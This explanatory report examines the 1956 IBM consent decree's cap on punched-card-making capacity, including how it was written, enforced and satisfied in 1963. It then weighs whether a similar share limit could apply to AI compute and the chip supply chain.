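# The 1956 IBM Consent Decree's Limit on Card-Making Capacity as a Model for AI Compute

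## Punched cards, IBM and the supply of AI compute

In January 1956 International Business Machines (IBM), the leading American maker of data-processing machines, settled an antitrust suit with the United States government. One term covered punched cards, the paper cards that IBM's machines read. IBM agreed that in seven years it would give up any card-making capacity it then held above half the national total. The term applied to blank cards and the presses that made them, and did not limit IBM's share of tabulating machines or computers.

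Today a handful of companies own most of the world's AI compute, the computing capacity of chips built to train and run AI models. A rule modelled on the 1956 decree would make a firm give up any AI compute or chip-making capacity it held above a stated share on a fixed date. The comparison is inexact because the supply chains differ. IBM printed cards on its own presses and sold them directly to users. An AI chip passes through several companies' factories before reaching a data centre, and the company that trains a model on it often owns none of the equipment.

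### The card and the press

A punched card stores data as holes in stiff paper. Herman Hollerith developed the method in the 1880s, in time for the 1890 US census. Police forces later kept criminal records on cards, libraries tracked books with them, and some utilities printed bills directly onto them. According to IBM's own history of the product, the standard card it introduced in 1928 measured 7⅜ by 3¼ inches and had 80 columns and, from 1930, 12 rows. Each column held one character, so a card held about 80 characters.

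*United States v. International Business Machines Corporation* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 1956), the court order, uses the more formal term "tabulating card" and defines it by function, as a card for recording data in punched holes that a machine then senses. "Tabulating card machinery" in the order means the equipment for making cards. The order defines the machines that read cards separately, and the limit on capacity did not apply to them.

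Working with punched cards took three kinds of machine, which the federal judge Woolsey (1935) described in an earlier antitrust case, *United States v. International Business Machines Corp*. A clerk made the holes with a punch. A sorter then grouped the cards by the position of their holes, at 300 to 400 cards a minute, and a tabulator added up or recorded the data at about 150 a minute. In IBM's machines, the card passed over small electrical brushes. Paper does not conduct electricity, so current flowed only where a brush made contact through a hole, and the timing of that contact determined what the machine registered. Remington Rand, IBM's only competitor in such machines, instead used pins that dropped into the holes.

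A tabulator was useless without cards. Every new record needed a fresh card, and users had to copy old cards onto new ones when they wore out from repeated use. Edges frayed by handling or paper swollen by damp could cause a jam, as a former user recalls in the Computer History Museum's *IBM Card Folklore*. Customers rented the machines by the month, so an idle tabulator still cost money. In the mid-1930s, by Woolsey's figures, IBM was making about three billion cards a year and had some 4,300 tabulators in use in the United States, or roughly 700,000 cards a year for each machine. IBM's leases also required customers to buy those cards from IBM, until the Supreme Court struck down this requirement in 1936.

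Making the cards was a printing job with unusually tight tolerances. A speck of carbon in the paper could close a circuit where no hole existed. IBM therefore ran all its paper over fine electrical brushes to find conducting spots, and cut out or marked the bad stretches. If a card was slightly too thin, the machine might draw in two at once and jam. Staff drew each customer's layout on a large sheet, reduced it photographically and engraved it on a printing cylinder.

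The cylinder went into a type of rotary press that the IBM engineer Fred Carroll developed in the 1920s. According to IBM's *A legacy of invention*, Carroll's design replaced separate flatbed presses and cutting machines with cylinders that cut the cards as they moved. The first model made 460 cards a minute, nearly four times the old rate, and later ones reached 850, or about 51,000 an hour. By 1937 IBM had 32 presses at Endicott, New York, turning out between 5 and 10 million cards a day. It was fairly simple to calculate how many cards a manufacturer could make from the number of presses, their speed and the hours they ran.

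IBM had argued in the earlier case that cards were too delicate to leave to outsiders. Woolsey was unpersuaded because the Government Printing Office was already making cards that worked in IBM's machines, and other suppliers sold suitable paper, which no patent or secret process protected. A competent printer with the right press could make the cards.

As late as the mid-1950s, cards brought in roughly 20% of IBM's revenue and 30% of its profit, by IBM's own account, so a dollar of card sales earned about 1.7 times as much profit as a dollar from the rest of the company. Reason's *IBM* (1974) puts the company's total income for 1954 at $460 million, so card sales must have been near $90 million a year. Cards had long been important to IBM. Justice Stone (1936), in *International Business Machines Corporation v. United States*, gave its average annual receipts over the previous ten years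 as $3.2 million from cards and $9.7 million from machines.

### The 1952 complaint and its settlement

The government sued again on January 21, 1952, alleging that IBM had monopolised the tabulating industry in breach of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against monopoly. IBM's *Business Conduct Guidelines*, a booklet that the company issued to its staff in 1975, boils the complaint down to five main charges. Government lawyers went over the same ground twenty years later, when IBM asked the court to end the decree, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Preliminary Statement of Issues* (1995) supplies some of the particulars:

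1. IBM leased its machines and refused to sell them. A single charge covered the rental, instruction, repair and maintenance, which left little room for independent repairers.
2. It tied up patents, inventions and know-how. Customers who experimented with a leased machine risked losing the lease, and the government alleged that IBM used this control to get hold of inventions that other people made.
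3. It restrained the growth of rival card manufacturers.
4. It restrained the growth of rival service bureaus, businesses that processed other companies' data on tabulating machines for a fee.
5. It restrained the growth of a market in used machines. Customers who could only rent had nothing to resell.

For most of this the government wanted changes in IBM's conduct, but for cards and service bureaus it asked the court to order divestiture, the compulsory sale of both businesses. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Memorandum in Support of Partial Termination* (1995), the government worried that IBM could subsidise its own bureau and so undercut independent ones. The card business was much more valuable, and losing it would have cost IBM about a third of its profit. It was also fairly easy to separate from the rest of the company, because a card maker did not need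 to build tabulators and whoever bought IBM's presses could have kept selling to the same users.

IBM denied the charges. After long negotiations, the two sides settled the case on January 25, 1956 with a consent decree. A consent decree is a court order that a judge enters on terms the government and the defendant have agreed to, without a trial or a finding of guilt. It binds the defendant like any other court order. IBM warned employees in its booklet that a violation could bring a fine or imprisonment.

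By settling, IBM avoided the risk of a defeat at trial, which private plaintiffs could have used as evidence in suits for triple damages. The government won permanent rules on how IBM sold, leased and serviced its machines. The 1952 complaint had been about tabulating equipment, but the rules also covered electronic computers because government lawyers feared that a decree without them would be obsolete before it took effect. In return, the Department of Justice wrote in 1995, the government gave up more drastic remedies such as divestiture.

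IBM kept its card business but accepted a limit of half the national card-making capacity, a negotiated compromise between the divestiture the government had demanded and none at all. No judge heard evidence on whether IBM had held back rival card makers as the complaint alleged, or on how small its share would have to be for competition to work. Anyone who takes the 50% figure as a precedent for AI therefore has to justify it anew.

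### How AI compute reaches its users

The supply of AI compute begins with chip design. Nvidia is the best-known designer, and AMD, Google and the Chinese company Huawei also have their own AI chips. Google obtains its chips, called TPUs, through Broadcom, another American chip company. Designers produce the plans for a processor, including its circuit layout and much of its software, and generally leave the manufacturing to other companies.

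The most advanced chips are usually made by TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. TSMC is a foundry, which means it makes chips to other companies' designs. It builds up the circuits layer by layer on silicon discs called wafers, which its customers compete to reserve. In *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*, Chen (2026) reported in July that Nvidia and other AI chip companies still faced shortages because TSMC's advanced capacity remained tight, and that some of the demand was spilling over to other foundries.

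The processor also needs nearby memory that can feed it data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory does this by stacking memory chips, and it comes from different manufacturers: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) describes how demand from AI has reshaped the memory market and caused shortages in other industries. Chip designers have tried to secure their supplies. Nvidia announced a multiyear partnership with SK Hynix to develop new memory. In November 2026, *AI* (Parekh, 2026) relayed a report that TSMC was considering making a type of advanced memory, which it does not yet produce, at Nvidia's request.

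In the packaging process that TSMC calls CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the manufacturer mounts the processor and its memory stacks side by side on a shared base with very dense wiring between them. TSMC is the main supplier here too, and packaging has been as scarce as fabrication, so a company can have its wafers and still be unable to deliver. In December 2026 EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* listed advanced packaging, optical components and printed circuit boards among the constraints on Broadcom, along with the wafers themselves. Card-making had no comparable constraint, because a manufacturer with a press and suitable paper had nearly everything it needed.

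Finished chips go into servers, which go into data centres. Most of the world's AI compute belongs to the hyperscalers, the largest data-centre owners: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Smaller specialists such as CoreWeave own chips mainly to rent them out. Nvidia said the cloud divisions of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle would be among the first to offer its Rubin chips. Ownership is sometimes unclear. *AI Chip Owners*, the research organisation Epoch AI's continuing effort to work out who controls the world's AI chips, notes that a data-centre developer or outside investors may hold part of the equipment through a joint venture. Epoch AI informally assigns such chips to the technology company behind the project, which is reasonable for research but would be a weak basis for a court order.

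The users are at the end of the chain. Hyperscalers use some of their chips for their own products, such as search and ad selection, and rent out others. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are among the biggest customers. Two of the best known, OpenAI and Anthropic, rent most of their compute. OpenAI has relied chiefly on Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic on Amazon and Google, though Epoch AI reports that both want compute of their own and that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI divisions presumably use mainly their parent companies' chips. Microsoft also rents some capacity from smaller cloud companies and sublets it to its own customers. Meta has huge data centres of its own but has also signed deals to rent from Google and CoreWeave.

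IBM's old business covered parts of several of these stages. IBM designed and built its tabulators, as Nvidia designs chips. It kept ownership of the machines and rented them out, as a cloud company does now, and it also sold the results of processing through its service bureaus. Google, which designs chips, owns data centres, rents out capacity and trains its own models, is probably the closest modern equivalent to the whole company. But the 1956 limit applied only to the cards, a cheap consumable that other firms could learn to make and that customers could buy from a new supplier without replacing their machines.

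The 1956 limit can serve as a model only if at least one of these stages resembles card-making closely enough. Fabrication and packaging seem the closest literal match, since both are manufacturing and their capacity can be counted. But TSMC's plants are far harder to copy than a Carroll press, and TSMC makes chips for companies that compete with one another. Nvidia sells something its customers cannot easily do without, but it has no equivalent of the Endicott press room to hand over. The hyperscalers have physical capacity they could sell, but it consists of data-processing machines, a part of IBM's business that the limit did not cover.

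## How the 50 per cent limit was written and enforced

The card limit was a single sentence, Section X(d) of the decree that the US District Court for the Southern District of New York entered on January 25, 1956. The sentence left much unsettled, including what "capacity" meant. IBM and the government settled most of this in a second order in January 1963, days before the limit was due to take effect.

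### The sentence in the decree

Section X(d) allowed IBM to keep up to 50% of national card-making capacity. The calculation compared IBM's capacity with the combined capacity of all other manufacturers, so it did not matter whether one large rival or fifty small printers owned the remaining presses. Presses abroad did not count. IBM could not avoid the limit by moving presses into a subsidiary, because the decree also bound every company in which IBM held more than half of the voting stock.

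The limit applied only to IBM's share on January 25, 1963, seven years after the decree. Until then, IBM could hold any share and install as many new presses as it could use. For the first five years, IBM had to help newcomers with presses, paper and technical information, which left them two more years to put their equipment to work before the test date.

The decree set no interim targets and did not require a yearly count of presses. IBM had to send the Attorney General annual figures on the tabulating machines and computers it sold and leased, but not on card-making. A general inspection clause let government lawyers read IBM's records, interview its staff and demand written reports. The decree gave them no such rights over other card makers, which were not parties to the case, even though nobody could work out IBM's percentage without knowing how many presses those companies had.

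From January 25, 1960, four years after the decree, IBM could ask the court to release it from divestiture if it could show either that "substantial competitive conditions" existed in the manufacture, sale and distribution of cards, or that divestiture was not then "necessary or appropriate". The burden of proof was on IBM.

Neither ground involved a percentage. Even with 65% of the presses, IBM might have obtained a release by showing that customers had plenty of other suppliers and switched freely between them. The second ground was looser still, and might have covered an argument that cards were becoming obsolete. That argument was already circulating during the negotiations. In a 1955 memorandum that the U.S. Department of Justice later cited, a government lawyer wrote that IBM's president, Thomas Watson Jr., had predicted that card-operated accounting machines would be out of use within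 five years. The machines were still in use after five years, and IBM had obtained no release by the time the test was applied.

Section X(d) left the practical terms of any divestiture for the court to approve later, including which presses IBM would have to give up, who could buy them and what they would cost. It also did not define capacity, which was potentially a more serious omission. A lawyer could have argued that capacity meant the number of cards a firm had printed in the past year, the number it could print in a normal working day, or the number it could print by running every press around the clock. The choice would hardly have mattered for a firm far above the limit, but IBM turned out to be very close to it.

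### The order of January 1963

On January 14, 1963, Judge David Edelstein, who had also signed the original decree, signed an order replacing Section X(d). The order, which IBM reprinted in its 1975 conduct booklet, was negotiated, as the decree had been. Its obligations replaced all the old ones, so the exit condition also disappeared.

The order defined a firm's capacity as the number of tabulating cards per hour that its presses could make from card stock at the manufacturer's rated speed. This made capacity fairly easy to count, because anyone with a list of a company's presses by model could look up the rated speeds and add them. The fastest of the Carroll presses described earlier made about 51,000 cards an hour, so a printer with ten of them would have had a capacity of about 510,000 cards an hour, even if it left half of them idle. Rival firms would have had to disclose what equipment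 they owned, but not their orders or production figures.

Rated speed is a poor measure of how many cards a firm actually makes. If IBM had half the country's rated capacity and its rivals had the other half, but IBM ran two shifts a day and they ran one, IBM would have printed two-thirds of the country's cards. The rating also ignored breakdowns and the time needed to switch a press from one customer's design to the next. IBM presumably supplied the manufacturer's rating for presses it had built itself.

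The order moved the test date back slightly, to December 31, 1962. That was two weeks before the judge signed, so neither side could change the result by buying or retiring presses afterwards. IBM and the government were to agree on how much capacity IBM had to give up, subject to the court's approval. If they could not agree, either could ask the judge to decide.

IBM then had until September 1, 1963 to complete the divestiture and file a report with the court and the Attorney General. The steps were as follows:

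1. By June 1 at the latest, IBM had to take the surplus presses out of production.
2. For 90 days it had to offer them to every company that held a licence under its card or card-machinery patents. It also had to sell to any other buyer who asked.
3. It could charge no more than the price of a new press of the same model, less 10% for each full year of age. For a press more than eight years old, the most it could charge was 25% of the new price.

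An offer that began on June 1 would have closed only a few days before the deadline. The price rule came from the part of the decree that covered selling used tabulating machines to the customers renting them. A three-year-old press could sell for at most 70% of the new price, and a seven-year-old press for at most 30%. After the eighth year the ceiling stayed at 25%, and there was no minimum. Without a ceiling, IBM could have asked so much that no small printer would buy, and then pointed to the lack of interest.

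The order also required that any press IBM gave up be capable of making "special feature" cards, so IBM could not meet its obligation by giving up presses that were good only for the plainest work. An ordinary card was a single cut card of the standard size, blank or printed on one side in one colour, with nothing more elaborate than a cut corner or two, a stripe or a coated edge. Every other card counted as a special-feature card, including cards with numbering, scoring, pre-punched holes or printing on the back, and cards that came in sets or continuous rolls.

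The order did not specify what would happen if the 90 days passed without a buyer. IBM would still have had to divest, and the court had kept the power to issue further directions, so the two sides would probably have gone back to the judge.

### What IBM had to sell

IBM had 51.6% of national capacity, according to its booklet, and sold enough presses to come down to 50%. It seems to have finished in August 1963, just before the deadline.

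IBM had 51.6% of the country's total capacity, 1.6 percentage points over the limit. It could have reached 50% by selling that excess to rivals, which would have meant giving up about 3% of its own capacity (1.6 out of 51.6). If all its presses had run at the same speed, that would have been roughly one press in 32.

Scrapping the same presses would not have brought IBM down to half. It would have kept 50 units, but the total would have fallen to 98.4, leaving it with a share of 50.8%. To reach 50% by scrapping alone, IBM would have had to destroy some number of units *x* such that

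(51.6 − *x*) / (100 − *x*) = 0.5

which gives *x* = 3.2. IBM would then have had 48.4 units out of 96.8, the same as its rivals, after losing about 6% of its own capacity. More generally, a firm with share *s* that has to come down to a limit *c* must sell *s* − *c* of the total to rivals, or scrap (*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). When the limit is one half, scrapping always takes twice as much as selling.

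The order did not require IBM to scrap anything, and it set the amount IBM had to divest at the excess over half of the 1962 total. But the calculation shows why the offer to other card makers was important. A press that went to a rival moved capacity from IBM to a competitor, while one that was scrapped or went to a buyer abroad only reduced IBM's capacity and would have left customers with fewer presses to draw on.

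The burden of a 50% limit also depends heavily on how far a firm exceeds it when compliance is tested. The table shows IBM's case, followed by three hypothetical ones.

| Share on the test date | Sold to rivals, in points of the total | Part of the firm's own capacity | Scrapped instead, in points of the original total | Part of the firm's own capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51.6% (IBM) | 1.6 | 3% | 3.2 | 6% |
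| 60% | 10 | 17% | 20 | 33% |
| 75% | 25 | 33% | 50 | 67% |
| 90% | 40 | 44% | 80 | 89% |

A firm with 90% of capacity would have had to sell nearly half its presses, a major break-up of the business. IBM's sale was very small, and IBM could have avoided it if rivals had installed another 3.2 units before the end of 1962, increasing their own capacity by less than 7%. The compulsory sale itself can therefore have done very little to open up the card market. Any larger effect of the limit must have come from how IBM and its rivals behaved during the seven years beforehand.

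### The second test, in 1967

The 1963 order added a test to those in the decree. If IBM held more than half of the capacity to make special-feature cards on December 31, 1967, it had to divest the excess by September 1, 1968, under the same rules on offers and prices. The order gave no reason for the test. Standard cards were easy for a newcomer to copy, and the government may have worried that IBM would lose share in that market while keeping the more specialised work to itself.

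The decree also gave no rule for dividing up the capacity of a press that could make both kinds of card. The same machine could print numbered cards and then switch to plain ones, running at its rated speed for either. Counting its full rated speed as special-feature capacity would have been simplest, but it would have been a poor measure of how much special work each firm did.

The difficulty did not lead to another sale. A note in IBM's booklet records a determination that its capacity was under 50% at the end of 1967, which ended the obligation. Nobody had to measure IBM's share of all card-making capacity again. In principle, IBM could have passed the second test while holding well over half of total capacity, provided its lead was in plain cards.

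### What the limit left alone

Once IBM had sold its surplus in 1963, nothing in the order stopped it from installing new presses that autumn and going back above 50%. New presses for special-feature cards would have counted in the 1967 test, but plain-card capacity faced no further test. To object, the government would have had to ask the court to modify the decree or bring a new antitrust case, and the 1963 order expressly preserved both sides' positions in any later suit. Either way, the government would have had to argue its case again, whereas a continuing ceiling would have put IBM in breach as soon as it exceeded 50%.

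The limit applied to IBM's capacity to make cards, not to the number it sold. The June 1994 news report *U.S. Will Not Fight I.B.M. on Court Ruling* describes IBM as having to divest enough capacity that it produced less than half of the nation's cards, which confuses capacity with output. IBM had to give up presses, but it could print and sell as many cards as the remaining ones could produce. If rivals' presses stood idle because customers preferred IBM's cards, IBM was free to take the orders. Other parts of the decree restricted how IBM priced cards and forbade it to make machine customers buy them, but they did not limit how many it could sell.

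The 50 per cent limit did not cover machines, its largest omission measured by IBM's market position. IBM had about 90% of the tabulating machine market in the 1950s. Its share of the computer market rose from 56.1% in 1955 to 75.3% in 1956, the year of the decree, according to figures the U.S. Department of Justice took from a 1975 history of the industry. IBM could follow all of the decree's rules on selling, leasing and servicing machines and still supply nearly every computer in the country.

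IBM's leaders seem to have understood the bargain in much the same way. Thomas Watson Sr., who had built up the company, at first opposed signing. According to the 1994 report, his son, Thomas Watson Jr., reasoned that IBM should be willing to give up a profitable but slowing business in return for more freedom in computers. This retrospective account may make the decision look tidier than it was, but it fits the terms IBM accepted.

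In January 1969 the government sued IBM again. *U.S. Accuses I.B.M. of Monopolizing Computer Market* reported at the time that the suit alleged IBM held 74% of the market for general-purpose digital computers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Memorandum on the 1969 Case* (1995), the 1956 decree had tried to constrain how IBM used its power in computers, while the 1969 suit asked for divestiture. The government dropped the suit in 1982 without obtaining divestiture.

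## What changed in the card market, and why

In the mid-1930s, IBM made 81% of the cards and had one commercial rival, Remington Rand. In 1936 the Supreme Court stopped IBM from forcing its own cards on customers, but this seems to have changed very little over the next twenty years. The 1956 decree repeated that ban, added practical help for new card makers and threatened divestiture. By the end of 1962, before IBM's compulsory sale, other companies owned nearly half of American card-making capacity. But card use had been growing fast, and IBM was turning itself into a computer company, so the decree may not be the only cause.

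### The 1936 ruling and the next twenty years

IBM could end a lease if the customer ran anyone else's cards through the machine. Only the federal government could use cards it printed itself, and it had to pay 15% more rent to do so. The U.S. Supreme Court observed that this saved the government money only if it could make cards for less than 55% of IBM's price. That was because IBM took in about three dollars from machines for every dollar from cards, so 15% more rent equaled 46% of the card bill. The government still printed large quantities. IBM's receipts and output imply that it charged about $1.10 per thousand cards, so the government's printing suggests that a competent printer could make a thousand for 60 cents or less.

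IBM argued that its patents entitled it to control the cards, and that customers would blame its machines for errors caused by bad cards. The court rejected both arguments. The patents seemed to cover only cards with holes in them, and customers bought blank cards. In any case, the Clayton Act, the 1914 antitrust statute that governed the case, applied to patented goods too. The court said IBM could protect its reputation by advertising its own cards, warning customers about poor ones, or even insisting on cards that met its specifications.

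The ruling upheld a December 1935 decree by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York in *United States vs. International Business Machines Corporation, et al*. The decree voided the card clauses in IBM's leases, gave IBM six months to notify every customer in writing, and forbade it to vary rent according to whose cards a customer used. IBM and Remington Rand had already cancelled a 1931 agreement not to solicit card orders from each other's machine customers. From then on, any printer could legally sell cards to IBM's customers.

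Woolsey, who had decided the case at trial, doubted that many customers would leave. He expected some "disloyalties" at first but thought they would be "transitory". Cards made up about a quarter of what customers paid IBM, so a supplier who charged 10% less would have cut the total bill by only 2.5%. Customers had to weigh that saving against the risk of jams and false readings in a machine that IBM owned and repaired.

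Customers also had few other places to buy cards. Remington Rand did not test its cards electrically, and the agreed facts established only that they worked in IBM's 45-column machines, but 72% of the cards IBM sold had 80 columns. A printer new to card-making needed a fast rotary press, and the 1935 decree did not help anyone get one.

The 1956 decree did not record IBM's share of the card market. It must have been well above half, since a 50% limit with seven years' notice would otherwise have made little sense. IBM had about 90% of the tabulating machine market in the 1950s, up from 86% of the machines in use in 1935. If its customers were as loyal as Woolsey expected, its share of cards may well have been at least as high as the earlier 81%.

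IBM's card receipts rose about 27-fold, from $3.4 million in 1934 to roughly $90 million in 1954, or some 13-fold after inflation. Rivals had been free to compete for nearly all of the card market's growth in this period, but IBM seems to have taken most of it. In 1952 the government again accused IBM of holding back other card makers. Giving customers the right to buy cards elsewhere had achieved little while hardly anyone else made them.

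### The entry orders of 1956

The new decree left the earlier one in force and added terms meant to help other firms start making cards. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York ordered IBM to provide most of what a newcomer would need, but restricted nearly every item.

| Item | What IBM had to do | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Presses | Sell rotary presses of the types it used itself, in good condition and on reasonable terms | Five years; no more than 30 presses a year in total; only for card makers who could not get presses from ordinary manufacturers within a reasonable time |
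| Paper | Sell surplus card paper from its reserves at cost | Five years; only for card makers who could not get paper from American manufacturers |
| Existing patents on cards and card-making machinery | License them without royalty until they expired | Written application |
| Card patents acquired in the next five years | License them at a reasonable royalty | The applicant had to offer IBM a licence to its own card patents, also for a royalty |
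| Technical information | Supply working drawings, material specifications and production methods for no more than the cost of providing them | Five years; licensees only; only for products and machinery in commercial use during the five years before the decree |

The press order was a fallback for firms that ordinary press manufacturers could not supply in time, and it covered at most 150 presses for the whole industry over five years. The paper order was probably weaker. IBM could keep whatever paper it reasonably expected to need, so it might have had none to spare in a shortage, when a newcomer would most want it. Paper had not been much of an obstacle in the 1930s anyway.

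Access to IBM's patents and drawings may have mattered more. The Supreme Court had called IBM's patent claim over blank cards "dubious", but a small printer might still have hesitated to test it against a company of IBM's size. The decree removed that risk. It also barred IBM from suing over past infringement of its card patents, even by counterclaim. The drawings let a newcomer copy a working press instead of designing one, and IBM had to explain further if they proved inadequate. IBM did not have to share improvements it made after the decree, so a licensee had to make its own improvements to the 1956 designs.

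The other terms restricted how IBM could respond to a new competitor. IBM could not pressure paper or press manufacturers into refusing to supply other card makers, or discriminate "directly or indirectly" against machine customers who used outside cards. The Supreme Court had left IBM free in 1936 to require that cards meet its specifications, which meant IBM could write specifications that only its own cards met. The decree narrowed this opening by banning "arbitrary, unreasonable, or unnecessary specifications."

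IBM also had to charge all customers the same price for cards of the same grade, unless its costs differed or it was matching a competitor. If IBM charged everyone $1.00 per thousand and a newcomer offered one large customer 90 cents, IBM could match that price. But to charge 85 cents, it would have had to cut the price for all its other customers too, which would have been very expensive for a company with most of the market. If the government challenged a price difference, IBM had to prove it was justified. The rule made it harder for IBM to undercut new firms one customer at a time, though it may also have denied some customers a lower price.

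The orders to sell presses and paper and to supply technical information expired in January 1961. The royalty-free licences lasted as long as the patents did, and the bans on tying, discriminatory prices and arbitrary specifications had no expiry date. A firm that entered the market in the late 1950s could therefore expect some protection after the practical help ended.

### What the figures show for 1956 to 1968

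The best-documented change is the fall in IBM's share, from 81% of the cards made in 1935 to 51.6% of card-making capacity at the end of 1962. The first figure measures output and the second capacity, so if IBM kept its presses busier than its rivals did, the real fall was smaller than the difference between the two figures.

Even so, the rivals must have expanded a great deal. In 1935 other firms made 23 cards for every 100 that IBM made. By the end of 1962 they had 94 units of capacity for every 100 of IBM's. If IBM's share in 1956 was still about 81%, and output was a fair guide to capacity, the rivals' capacity roughly quadrupled relative to IBM's in seven years.

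There is much less information about who these rivals were. The 1963 order required IBM to offer its surplus presses to companies licensed under its card patents, so the court evidently expected there to be some licensees. But the order does not show how many new firms had entered the market, how large they were, how much of the new capacity belonged to the established competitor Remington Rand, or how many of the 150 presses IBM sold. IBM could have sold nearly all of them, or none if ordinary press manufacturers met the demand.

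The decree's design probably contributed to this gap. It did not require IBM to report on card-making each year, and it barred government lawyers from disclosing what they found in IBM's records, except in court proceedings or where the law required it. Those lawyers could therefore have known a good deal about the card market that never became public.

Card prices after 1956 are the most important missing evidence. Encouraging rivals was presumably meant to give customers cheaper or better cards, and a fall in IBM's share does not show that they got them. The mid-1930s price of $1.10 per thousand is a starting point, but a useful comparison would need prices from just before the decree and from the early 1960s, along with paper and labour costs.

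Evidence about IBM's profits covers the whole company. In 1994 the Harvard law professor Phillip Areeda called the decree's terms "pretty weak stuff", and *I.B.M. and the Limits of a Consent Decree* (Passell, 1994) reported that the terms apparently had little effect on IBM's growth or profitability in the 1960s and 1970s. *Reason* similarly said in 1974 that IBM had treated the new rules as "minor annoyances". These assessments may be right about the company without showing what happened to its card business. If IBM's card sales had fallen in proportion to its share, from 81% to 51.6% of an unchanged market, it would have lost a little over a third of its card profits. Cards earned about 30% of IBM's profit in the mid-1950s, so the loss would have been about 11% of the total, which a few years of growth in computers could easily have offset.

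### Why IBM's share fell

**Growth in demand** could have brought IBM's share close to half without IBM retiring any presses. If IBM had started at 81% and bought no new presses, its share would have fallen to 51.6% once total capacity had grown by 57%, or 6.7% a year for seven years. If IBM had started at 90%, total capacity would have had to grow by 8.3% a year. IBM's card receipts had grown by about 18% a year between 1934 and 1954, so both rates look achievable, even for a business whose growth was slowing.

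However, growth does not explain why the new capacity went to rivals. If every firm expands at the same rate, market shares stay the same. The card market grew enormously in the two decades before the decree, and IBM apparently kept most of it. Either the rivals' ability to expand or IBM's wish to expand must have changed after 1956.

**The entry orders** are an obvious candidate, since they addressed the problem the 1936 ruling had left alone. The press order alone was probably too small to account for the shift. In the mid-1930s IBM had about 32 presses for some three billion cards a year. If its presses had grown in proportion to its sales, it would have had the equivalent of about 870 by 1954 at unchanged card prices, or 430 if card prices had doubled along with prices in general. Running them two shifts a day would halve those numbers. Unless the true figure was near the bottom of that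 range, the order's 150 presses would have left rivals far short of IBM's capacity, and most of their new equipment must have come from ordinary press manufacturers.

The licences and drawings had no such numerical limit. A press manufacturer with a licence could have built IBM's designs for any card maker who wanted them, and the entry orders may have had most of their effect this way. Confirming this would require knowing who took out licences and what they built.

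**The coming divestiture** gave IBM a reason to hold back. Suppose IBM has *I* presses and its rivals have *R*, all equally fast. The number IBM must give up to reach half is then

*I* − (*I* + *R*) / 2 = (*I* − *R*) / 2

As long as IBM was above the limit, each press it added increased the amount it would later have to give up by half a press, and each press a rival added reduced that amount by half a press. IBM would be paid for the presses it sold, so it would not lose their full value, but it would be equipping its competitors. The chance of an early release from the divestiture gave IBM another reason to let rivals grow.

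A similar case suggests that companies do respond to this kind of threat. United Shoe Machinery, which leased most of the machines in American shoe factories, lost an antitrust case in 1953. The court made it offer machines for sale and loosen its lease terms, and reviewed the remedy ten years later. By then the company's share of sales and lease revenue had fallen from about 85% to 62%. *Injunctive Relief in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases* (Crandall and Elzinga, 2002) attributes the fall to the company keeping prices high so that competitors could get established, in order to avoid harsher treatment at the review. Average lease prices did rise over the period. The tactic eventually failed because the Supreme Court wanted a larger fall in its share, and the company had to give up about a third of its assets.

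Crandall and Elzinga are generally sceptical of such remedies, and both had consulted with Microsoft on antitrust matters. They infer United Shoe's motives from its prices and market share. The Cato Institute's *System Error* applies the same reasoning to the 1969 suit over IBM's computers, arguing that a firm threatened with a break-up is better off raising prices and letting its market share gradually fall. If IBM did this with cards, the limit made room for rivals while IBM's customers paid more, at least for a time.

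IBM's final share of 51.6% also fits this explanation. A company aiming for 50% could easily have missed by that much, since it did not control how many presses its rivals bought and the court had not yet defined capacity. But a company that ignored the limit could have reached the same figure by chance. IBM's press orders would be better evidence. If IBM cut them sharply after 1956 while its existing presses were fully occupied, the threat of divestiture would be a likely reason.

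IBM's shift to computers might have led it to neglect cards even without a decree. *Historical Narrative The 1950s* (Mancke, Fisher and McKie, 1980) gives IBM's American computer revenue as $30.8 million in 1952, $353 million in 1957 and $1,244 million in 1963. The 1957 figure is nearly four times what cards had earned in 1954, and the 1963 figure is more than thirteen times. The three economists prepared their history as evidence for IBM's defence in the 1969 suit, and the revenue figures come from a defence exhibit. The defence had an interest in portraying IBM's success as the result of an early commitment to computers, which is a reason for caution about their interpretation. There is less reason to doubt the totals, because government lawyers could check them against IBM's records.

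*U.S. Will Not Fight I.B.M. on Court Ruling* described Thomas Watson Jr. as willing to trade a slowing card business for more freedom in computers. This helps to explain why IBM signed the decree, but it is weaker evidence about what IBM did with its presses over the next seven years. If Watson had lost interest in cards, he could have sold presses early or let them wear out. Instead, IBM still had more than half the country's card-making capacity on the test date.

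Computers did not immediately make cards obsolete, either. Donald Hart of General Motors, whose testimony Mancke, Fisher and McKie quote, described people taking turns at an IBM 701 in the early 1950s, each feeding in cards and waiting for the result. Early computers could add to the demand for cards even as they displaced tabulators. Disks would eventually replace cards, and in 1956 IBM announced the 305 RAMAC, the first computer system with a disk drive. The drive held five million characters, as many as 62,500 full cards. A company building such machines had good reason to hesitate to buy presses that would last for many years. But IBM's rivals, who could read the same announcements, went on adding capacity.

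The shift to computers had little bearing on whether a new firm could get a press or use IBM's designs. It could have made IBM a less determined competitor, but customers still needed another supplier with suitable cards. Most plausibly, a growing market gave rivals room to expand, the entry orders made it easier for them to do so, and the threat of divestiture and the promise of computers both made IBM less inclined to stop them. Two measurements of IBM's share, taken 27 years apart, cannot show how much each factor contributed.

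The entry orders and the threat began on the same day in 1956 but ended at different times, which offers one way to separate their effects. The orders on presses, paper and drawings ended in January 1961, while the threat lasted until the end of 1962. If rivals did most of their expanding before 1961 and then slowed, practical help was probably important. If IBM held back its own purchases until the test date and resumed them in 1963, when only special-feature capacity still faced a test, the threat probably explains much of the change. Annual counts of presses by owner would do much to settle the question.

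## Other limits on one firm's share of a market

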